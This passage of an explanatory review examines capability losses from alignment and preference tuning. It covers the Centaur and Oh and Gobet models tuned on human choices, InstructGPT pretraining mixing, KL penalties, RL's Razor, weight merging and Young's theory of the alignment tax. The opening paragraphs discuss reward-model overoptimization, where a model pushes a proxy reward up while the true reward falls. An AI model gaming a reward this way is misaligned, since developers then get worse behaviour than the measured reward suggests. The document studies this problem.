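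In these experiments, a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller $d$, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimization in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. The same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

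More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. If the limit depends only on $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by just 40%.

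The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. The best gain grew roughly as predicted, including when a third of the labels were wrong. But for the smallest reward model, the researchers could not tell from the data whether the gain grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ or $\ln M$. They picked or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model, so the formula still needs to be tested on actual preference tuning.

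In all these studies, the "true reward" is another model's rating of a response, not a score in mathematics or reading, so a fall in it does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. When ability does fall, asking new raters to compare the heavily tuned model with an earlier version can help to identify the cause. If over-optimisation is responsible, they should prefer the earlier version. If they prefer the heavily tuned model despite its lower test scores, the cause is more likely to be forgetting or a bias in the raters' own preferences.

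## Which abilities are lost, and whether larger models lose less

Some researchers have trained language models to predict people's choices, including mistaken ones, and then given the models ordinary tests of ability. The results are the most direct evidence on whether learning to reproduce human judgements makes a model less capable. A model with 70 billion parameters kept its scores, but most models in a set of smaller ones got worse at mathematics and planning. Larger models may have enough capacity to learn human judgements without losing other abilities, but the smaller models' results only partly fit that explanation.

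### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* uses a text transcript of each participant's session. In one transcript from its supplement, a participant sorts shapes into two categories by pressing E or K and sees the right category after each choice. Small shapes belong to E and big ones to K. The participant gets 13 of the first 16 shapes wrong, then gradually learns the rule and makes few mistakes.

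Training used the standard next-token objective but computed the loss only on participants' responses. Psych-101 has about 254 million tokens, so if most responses are a single token, only about one token in 24 contributed to the loss.

The researchers also left Llama's own weights unchanged. They added a pair of small matrices, called a low-rank adapter, to each of the model's linear layers. A layer that used to turn its input $X$ into $XW$ now computes

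$$Y = XW + \alpha\, X L_1 L_2,$$

where $W$ is the frozen weight matrix, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adapter, and training adjusts only $L_1$ and $L_2$. If $W$ has $h$ rows and $o$ columns, $L_1$ is $h \times r$ and $L_2$ is $r \times o$. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, which was 8 for Centaur. When $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million entries and the adapter has only 131,000. Over the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

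On participants whose data the researchers kept out of training, the average NLL was 0.58 for Llama and 0.44 for Centaur. Llama therefore gave a person's actual choice a typical probability of 56%, and Centaur gave it 64%. Models that psychologists designed for particular experiments had an average NLL of 0.56. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did on logical reasoning problems, which the researchers deliberately left out of Psych-101.

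Binz and colleagues tested Centaur for lost abilities using metabench, a shortened collection of six common tests that includes GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (broad knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They report that Centaur's scores stayed stable and in some cases improved. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), adds that the improvement on TruthfulQA was statistically significant. It plots the scores without listing them, so the size of any small losses is unclear.

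After Centaur was trained to predict millions of human choices, many of them wrong, it became less likely to repeat the popular falsehoods tested by TruthfulQA. This result counts against the view that a model trained on human mistakes will make more mistakes itself. But the mistakes in Psych-101 mostly come from tasks such as sorting shapes or choosing between gambles, so Centaur had little chance to learn the misconceptions that TruthfulQA covers.

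Centaur also did better than Llama at every task in CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments. Several of these closely resemble experiments in Psych-101, so the gains show that training on human data can improve a model at the tasks people were doing, but they aren't evidence that it improves unrelated abilities.

### Smaller models trained on the same choices

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them for lost abilities. The eight were five Qwen3 base models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and three Llama base models (1 to 8 billion). They closely followed Centaur's training method, but used adapters of rank 16 and did not compress the original weights.

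The table shows how each score changed, in percentage points. Figures in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | **−25** | **−15** | −5 | **−17** | **−12** | **−5** | 0 | **−10** |
| Planning (average of 14 tasks) | **−4** | **−7** | **−5** | **−6** | **−5** | **−15** | −2 | −3 |
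| Questions in a dialogue (CoQA, F1) | **−11** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | **−7** | **−5** | −3 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | −2 | −9 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | −9 | −5 | −6 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −5 | +1 |
| Science questions (ARC) | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −1 | +3 | −5 | +5 | +3 | −1 | +4 | +5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | −2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
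| Logical reasoning (LogiQA) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Last word of a passage (Lambada) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | **+2** | +1 |

Mathematical ability fell most, with significant losses in six of the eight models. The Qwen3 8B base model solved 83% of GSM8K problems in *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on another family of small models. If it started near that level before being trained on human choices, that training reduced its correct answers by about a fifth.

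Planning scores also fell significantly in six models, but some of the results look more like a change in how the models answered than a loss of planning skill. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest Llama model lost 47 points. Guessing gives 50%, so unless the model started at 97% or higher, it ended up below chance. A model that has lost planning skill can still guess, so one that nearly always scores below chance has probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring software accepts, or has begun to favour one answer on a test where the other is usually right.

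Oh and Gobet describe the language and cognitive tasks as the most stable, with average changes of no more than 2 points for any model. Within those averages, three of the four smallest models lost 5 to 11 points on CoQA. The averages exclude EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding with a different scale, on which the smallest Qwen3 model lost 44.7 points and Llama 3B gained 22.9. Such large changes in opposite directions are hard to explain by a general gain or loss of understanding.

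Scores on ethical questions were also erratic. Qwen3 0.6B gained 56 points on one test about virtues, while Llama 8B lost 16. Oh and Gobet don't interpret these results, but a model can gain this much by changing its default answer. If 80% of the right answers are "no", a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" raises its score from 20% to 80%.

Some losses without a bold figure are not negligible. The metabench tests are short, so even a nine-point fall on HellaSwag or MMLU did not reach significance. HellaSwag scores fell in all eight models, which would happen less than 1% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely and the models' results were independent. The results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions, but a small general loss is still plausible. A paired analysis of each question would be more likely to detect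 it than the unpaired tests that Oh and Gobet seem to have used.

### What the comparison models rule out

Oh and Gobet compared their models with ones tuned on other data, including Hermes and Nemotron, which were trained mainly for instruction-following and reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B had an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 0.92 on Psych-101 before tuning and 0.64 after training on human choices. Hermes 8B scored 0.98 and Nemotron 8B scored 1.43. The Centaur preprint reports a similar comparison at 70 billion parameters, in which none of three models tuned for other purposes predicted people better than Llama.

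These comparisons show that the improved fit came from the behavioural data and not just from further training. They do not show whether the behavioural data also caused the loss in mathematics, because the researchers compared the models only on how well they predicted people. Tuning the same base models on equally long transcripts of something else might have reduced their GSM8K scores just as much.

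Hermes and Nemotron would be poor controls even if someone tested their mathematics, because their developers used different data, methods and amounts of training, and some of that training was meant to improve reasoning. A closer control would keep the Psych-101 transcripts but replace each participant's response with the correct one wherever the task has a right answer. If GSM8K scores fell by the same amount, human mistakes could not be the cause.

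Socrates 8B, another comparison model, was trained to predict responses to social science surveys. Its average NLL on Psych-101 was about 15, which means it typically gave the key a participant pressed a probability of about one in three million. Random guessing among the allowed keys would have averaged about 1. Oh and Gobet suggest that learning how populations respond can interfere with predicting one person's successive choices. That may be true, but a score this far worse than chance also suggests that Socrates no longer treated a single key as a likely form of answer.

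### Do small models run out of capacity?

Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models can hold both abilities, while smaller ones have to give up some mathematics to learn how people behave. The largest Qwen3 model lost 12 points and the smallest lost 25, which fits this suggestion. But the loss does not fall steadily with size, since the 4B model lost 5 points and the 8B model lost 17. The correlation between the logarithm of size and the loss is −0.59 across the five Qwen3 models. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

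Some of the unevenness may be noise. The reported significance levels imply a standard error of roughly 4 points for each change, so the 12-point gap between the 4B and 8B models is about two standard errors of the difference. Among several models, the oddest gap would be that large fairly often by chance. The capacity explanation could therefore still be right, but these data are too imprecise to establish it.

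The Llama models lost 5, 0 and 10 points as size increased, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. A model that solves few problems before tuning cannot lose many points, which may account for the small loss at 1 billion parameters. The planning results also give the explanation little support. The smallest Qwen3 model lost 4 points and the largest lost 5, although the smallest Llama model lost far more than the other two Llama models.

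Small models learned the human data easily, which is also hard to reconcile with a capacity limit. On held-out participants, the 0.6B model had an NLL of 0.528 after tuning, only 0.019 worse than the 14B model. With higher-rank adapters, it matched a much larger model trained with low-rank ones. Predicting people in familiar experiments evidently doesn't need billions of parameters, and for one such task it may not even need tuning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that when untuned language models were given information about the structure of a two-stage decision task, their fit to people's choices was in some cases not significantly different from Centaur's.

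Smaller models may have lost more mathematical ability because training changed them more. An adapter of rank $r$ on a square matrix of width $h$ adds a fraction $2r/h$ to its parameters. At rank 16, that is about 3% for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.6% for Qwen3 14B. The smaller models also had more to learn. Tuning reduced the NLL by 0.203 for the 0.6B model and 0.138 for the 14B model. Researchers could separate the effect of larger changes from that of model size itself by comparing models of different sizes after equal changes in their output probabilities.

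Comparing Centaur with these models can't show whether larger models lose less, because Centaur differs in more than size. Its adapters had half the rank, its original weights were compressed to four bits, and the two groups may have run the tests differently. Oh and Gobet varied the rank from 4 to 64 when measuring fit to people, but tested general abilities only at rank 16. The Centaur preprint also describes Minitaur, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained by the same recipe, and testing it could help. If Minitaur kept its GSM8K score, the recipe would be a better explanation than size for why Centaur kept its score.

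### Model size and preference tuning

The idea that larger models escape the loss comes from earlier work on preference tuning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Afterwards, the small models did considerably worse on a range of language tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when given only the question, and did about as well as before when the prompt also contained worked examples.

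The gain disappeared when the questions came with worked examples. This suggests that RLHF made the larger models better at understanding what a question asked for, which the examples would have shown them anyway, and probably gave them little new knowledge. Still, the study found that the larger models avoided the losses seen in the smaller ones, at least on those tests.

More recent studies are mixed on whether larger models lose less. Of the five models Ibrahim and colleagues tested, only the smallest clearly lost general knowledge after warmth training. But training on short refusals badly damaged reasoning in Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, and in Hasan and colleagues' experiment only the smaller models gained emotional skill. Larger size may protect a model's abilities from mild training, but not from training that strongly discourages the behaviour a test requires.

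None of these newer studies repeats the experiment by Bai and colleagues with current models, because none trained models on people's ratings while varying only model size. The studies also used different training data from one another, so differences between their results cannot be attributed to size alone. Model generation also matters, as newer Qwen models lose more of their fit to people in post-training than older ones did.

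### Why mathematics might suffer first

Mathematics is not always the ability that suffers most, as a comparison with earlier experiments shows.

| What the model learned from | Larger losses | Small or no losses |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices (Oh and Gobet) | School mathematics, some planning tasks | Broad knowledge, logical reasoning |
| People's rankings of responses (Ouyang and colleagues) | Reading comprehension, translation | Judging whether a text is positive or negative |
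| Warm responses (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Factual questions answered in free text | School mathematics; broad knowledge in four of five models |
| Short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | Mathematics and science problems | Not tested |
| Preferences for long analyses (Yuan) | Sorting queries with one-word labels | Extracting details |

In several of these cases, models lost most on tests that required a different kind of output from what they had just learned to produce. Training on Psych-101 teaches a model to give very short responses, while GSM8K problems usually require several lines of working. Yuan suggested a similar explanation for the loss on one-word labels. Models trained on warm responses, which were still full answers, could still do mathematics.

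The masked training loss could make this worse. Training on Psych-101 counts only the participants' responses, so it doesn't reward the model for continuing to write clear explanations. If a tuned model gives a number immediately instead of working towards it, its score will fall even if it can still do every step. This explanation also fits the lower scores on CoQA, which also requires written answers, and the stable scores on LogiQA, which is multiple-choice.

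This explanation is still a guess made after seeing the results, and it does not account for why Llama 3B lost no mathematical ability. The tuned models may have written shorter solutions, but Oh and Gobet did not report whether they did. A simple test would be to give each model the first line of a worked solution and see whether its accuracy recovers.

Small errors that add up over several steps could also contribute. If accuracy per step falls from 96.4% to 92.1%, accuracy on a five-step problem falls from 83% to 66%, which is about the loss in Qwen3 8B. Slight damage to every skill would then show up clearly in mathematics but hardly at all on one-step questions. It would be even harder to detect with multiple-choice tests, because a model that can no longer work out the answer can still pick the right option by chance.

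No one has measured the accuracy of individual steps in these models, but the planning tasks give some indirect evidence. One task is to predict what will be true after a single action, and another is to judge whether a whole sequence of actions is a valid plan. If errors accumulated, scores should fall more on the second task. In the multiple-choice versions, scores on the single-action task fell in all eight models, significantly in five. Scores on the whole-plan task did not fall significantly in any model and rose by 15 points in Qwen3 8B. Results from the yes-or-no versions were less clear, with significant losses on whole plans in two of the larger models.

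A third possibility is that the models learned to make human mistakes. People often make arithmetic errors, and a model trained to predict those errors might reproduce them. But Psych-101 contains little multi-step mathematics, and a general tendency to reason like a fallible person should also have lowered scores on LogiQA and TruthfulQA, which did not change significantly in any of the eight models. Examining the wrong answers on GSM8K would be more informative, since human-like errors should look different from solutions that stop too early or skip the working.

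How far a subject is from the training data is not enough to predict which abilities a model will lose. Oh and Gobet attribute the losses partly to this distance, but the models kept most of their ability to answer science and general knowledge questions, which are also far removed from gambles and memory experiments.

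## Whether the loss can be avoided

A better training method should remove a loss of ability that comes from a poor method, but no method will fully remove one that comes from a conflict between two goals. In vision, gLocal made CLIP more human-like without the loss of accuracy that the naive method caused. The remedies for language models also recover much of the ability lost in tuning, though each involves a trade-off.

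### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of InstructGPT's losses by adding a term to the RLHF objective. The training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second rewards the model for predicting text $x$ from GPT-3's original training data, with a weight of $\gamma$. The researchers used $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. The second part penalizes a change in the model's weights that raises the reward but makes French text harder to predict.

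The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| WSC (%) | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

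The added text reversed all of the fall on SQuADv2 and QuAC, and about three quarters of it in translation and on DROP with worked examples. It helped much less on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1, and the RLHF model trained with the added text 15.2.

The model also became less truthful. The share of its TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share of true answers fell from 55% to 30%, slightly below GPT-3's 31%. A plausible reason is that web text contains the misconceptions that preference tuning had taught the model to avoid, so training it to predict that text brings some of them back.

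Mixing doubled the training time, but the whole RLHF run still took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Access to data is often a bigger obstacle, since developers who tune someone else's model seldom have its original training text. Choosing a mixture can also be difficult. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, criticize data mixing in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* because it relies heavily on expert knowledge and can push a model in conflicting directions.

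### Stronger KL penalties

A stronger KL penalty needs no extra data, but in the InstructGPT experiments it never fully restored the lost scores. It also restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.02$ that is $e^{50}$, which is almost no restraint, although real training stops long before it reaches this solution. With $\beta = 2$, the strongest penalty that Ouyang and colleagues tried, the factor is only 1.65, so the model hardly learns what people prefer. Human ratings of the outputs were best when $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both at $\beta = 2$ and with no penalty.

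Kiegeland and colleagues had the same problem when they tuned GPT-2 on reading times. A stronger penalty protected text prediction but reduced the gain in fit.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

A penalty keeps a model close to its starting point but lowers the reward it reaches. Some training methods may keep the model closer without lowering the reward, because a task often has many equally good solutions and some of them require less change.

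Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT on responses from other sources with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a programming test. Models that learned the new task by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old scores. SFT models that did equally well on the new task lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

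Suppose a model gives one correct response a probability of 50%, another correct response 10%, and wrong responses the remaining 40%. If training removes the wrong responses and keeps the ratio between the correct ones the same, their probabilities become 83% and 17%. The KL divergence from the original model is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If an SFT dataset instead always uses the second response, the model learns to give that response a probability of 100%, and the divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Both models are always right, but the SFT model has changed much more.

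Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first solution is the closest one that is always right. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent, provided that the reward only marks answers as right or wrong and the possible models meet some mathematical conditions.

To test whether this distance explains forgetting, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58%, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much the network forgets. In the language models, where both quantities are harder to measure, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

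The choice of responses also mattered more than the algorithm. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a DPO-like method that used a fixed set of good and bad responses caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise finds less forgetting with reinforcement learning across several model families, and attributes this mainly to training on the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty. It suggests developers could get much of the benefit with less computation by collecting fresh outputs only at the start of each pass through the data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests that SFT can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style, which can shift its decisions about content.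 Its analysis covers only a simple linear model that outputs one token.

This remedy may work less well for human preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, not answers that people liked. InstructGPT also learned from its own outputs during RLHF, yet that stage lowered its SQuADv2 score by 14 points. One possible reason is that a right-or-wrong reward stops changing the model once its answers are right, whereas a preference score can nearly always go higher.

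Rewarding a model for matching a randomly chosen person's choice would also destroy the probabilities that make it a good predictor of people. If 60% of people choose A, the model gets the most reward by always choosing A, which matches 60% of people, compared with 52% if it chose A 60% of the time. Rewarding the log probability the model assigns to each person's choice would avoid this, but that is the same objective as SFT on the choices.

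### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

Weight interpolation, the model averaging that worked best in Lin and colleagues' comparison, requires no further training. The averaged model can be more accurate than both the tuned and untuned models. Let $t$ be the share of the tuned weights in the average, and suppose, in an invented example, that accuracy is $70 + 8t - 10t^2$ percent. Accuracy is 70% before tuning ($t = 0$) and 68% after it ($t = 1$), so comparing only those two models would suggest a trade-off between accuracy and human approval. But accuracy is 71.6% at $t = 0.4$, because tuning moved the weights in a useful direction before going too far, and it is back to 70% at $t = 0.8$. If approval rises in proportion to $t$, a developer could therefore keep 80% of the gain in approval with no loss of accuracy.

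Hu, Minixhofer and Collier looked for such points in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, a 2025 preprint published in 2026 at ACL, a language-processing conference. They merged base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their released instruction-tuned versions, varying the mix in steps of 0.1. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave nearly the same results.

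Tuning changed the accuracy of seven Gemma and Qwen models on MMLU-Pro by no more than 3 points in either direction, but their calibration error rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the tuned models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching improvement in accuracy.

The table compares the two versions of Gemma 3 12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. ToxiGen concerns hateful text, and safer models score higher on it.

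| Weight on tuned model ($t$) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | Hard mathematics (%) | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At $t = 0.4$, the merged model beat the better of the two originals on MMLU-Pro by 1.9 points, and its calibration error was less than half that of the tuned model. This gain is unlikely to be luck, even though Hu and colleagues chose the best of nine merges by its test score. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and every merge from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.7$ beat both originals. The best merge of Gemma 3 27B was 2.5 points above the better original. Some of the other gains are less certain, such as a Llama merge's 1.5-point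 gain over its base model on GPQA, which has only 546 different questions.

Hu and colleagues report that the gains grow with model size. On MMLU-Pro, that holds for Gemma but not for Qwen, where the 3B model gained about 5 points over the better of its original models and the 7B model gained 2.3. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing on this test, although a merge close to the tuned version matched that version's accuracy with a third of its calibration error.

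Merging weakened other abilities. At $t = 0.5$, Gemma had lost almost 30 points on IFEval and 13 in mathematics compared with the tuned version. At $t = 0.9$, those losses were about a point each, and both accuracy on MMLU-Pro and calibration were still better than in the tuned version. But restoring even this tenth of the base model's weights lowered the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, which removed about two thirds of the gain from tuning. Qwen2.5 7B showed much the same drop.

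Whether merging removes the tax therefore depends on what the merged model has to preserve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed level of safety. If that level is the tuned Gemma's ToxiGen score, none of the merged models reaches it, however accurate.

The knowledge tests also scored the probabilities of the listed options, so the models could not reason at length before answering. Post-training teaches models to reason this way, and a tuned model might do better if the test allowed it. Comparing released models with their base models cannot show how much of the damage came from training on human preferences.

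### When a trade-off is unavoidable

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that slight capability losses remained even with methods that reduced them. These remaining losses might be unavoidable, but experiments alone cannot rule out a better method. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to work out mathematically when a loss must occur.

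Young treats a model's internal state at one layer as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. Safety improves fastest in one direction, the unit vector $v$, and a capability improves fastest in another, the unit vector $c$. Tuning shifts the state by $\delta$, whose length can be at most $B$ because of the KL penalty. The gains are

$$\Delta_S = v\cdot\delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c\cdot\delta.$$

If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

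$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

This is the Pareto frontier. The "tax rate" $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in the capability directions, or $\cos^2\alpha$ when there is only one capability. A developer who holds capability fixed can still gain $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$ in safety.

| Angle | Capability change when safety rises as far as possible | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Tax rate |
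|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | $+B$ | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | $+0.50B$ | $0.87B$ | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | $B$ | 0 |
| 120° | $-0.50B$ | $0.87B$ | 0.25 |
| 180° | $-B$ | 0 | 1 |

Even at 120°, where the two goals partly conflict, the developer can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing any capability. Every gain in safety requires an equal loss of capability only at 180°. Young describes an angle of 0° as the hard case, but according to the formula, safety and capability rise together at that angle. The tax rate is a square, so it is the same for a loss of capability as for a gain, and a developer would also need the sign to tell which it is.

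Protecting more capabilities leaves less room for improving safety. If their directions are unrelated to safety and effectively random, each adds about $1/d$ to the tax rate in a model with $d$ dimensions. With 400 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the rate is about 0.10, which still leaves 95% of the possible safety gain. This part of the tax shrinks as models get wider. Another part does not, because some skills overlap with what safety training tries to remove. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of readers as manipulation does. Researchers could test this by measuring the tax on each task across models of different widths, but Young has not done so.

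The theory relies on strong assumptions:

- The model represents safety and each capability as straight-line directions.
- Tuning makes only small changes, so those directions stay the same.
- Average performance matters, not the worst case.
- The chosen safety direction captures what people actually want.

The merging results cast doubt on the first two. If capability changed in proportion to $\delta$, accuracy would rise or fall steadily between the base and tuned models, and no merge could beat both. But several merges beat both on MMLU-Pro.

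Some newer training methods try to adjust a model without affecting the abilities they protect. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) remove the part of each safety update that would interfere with general abilities. They used 40% of a public set of human-annotated safety data and report no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. Young describes their results slightly less favourably, citing losses under 1% on most tests but exceptions in mathematics and programming.

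*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* takes a similar approach. Test scores are hard to use directly in training, so the method limits changes to the model's loss on reference data instead. It removes the first-order effect of an update on that loss, but the second-order effect, from curvature, remains and can matter when the weights move far. The reference data must also represent the abilities the developer wants to keep.

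Preventing forgetting may not be enough to avoid the loss. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* studies steering, which changes a model's internal representations after training. Steering can make a model more resistant to attacks and less biased, but it also reduces the model's ability to do basic tasks. It does not need to change the weights, so alignment can reduce ability without causing forgetting.

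### Matching people where they are wrong

Most of these remedies aim to restore benchmark scores, which does not necessarily restore a model's fit to human behaviour. Binz and colleagues suggest that existing remedies do not protect this fit, but did not test any. A remedy that keeps a model good at mathematics might even preserve the corrections that make it worse at predicting people who get the mathematics wrong.

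When most people give the same wrong answer, no single answer can be both correct and typical, so better data, a larger model or a different penalty cannot help. A model could still give each answer on request, and Hu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that one model can have both skills. They tested merged models on SimBench, which combines 20 datasets and measures how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people. The best merge scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. Merging can therefore improve predictions of people as well as accuracy on knowledge tests. Centaur also predicted people's choices well while keeping its scores on ordinary tests.

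However, neither experiment had a model give both the right answer and people's likely answers to the same questions. SimBench also measures predictions about groups, whereas Binz and colleagues found the loss in predictions of individual choices. A direct test would use questions that most people get wrong and request both kinds of answer to each, before and after tuning on human choices. If tuning improved the predictions of people's answers without lowering the number of right answers, the model would have learned to predict people's mistakes without making more of them itself.
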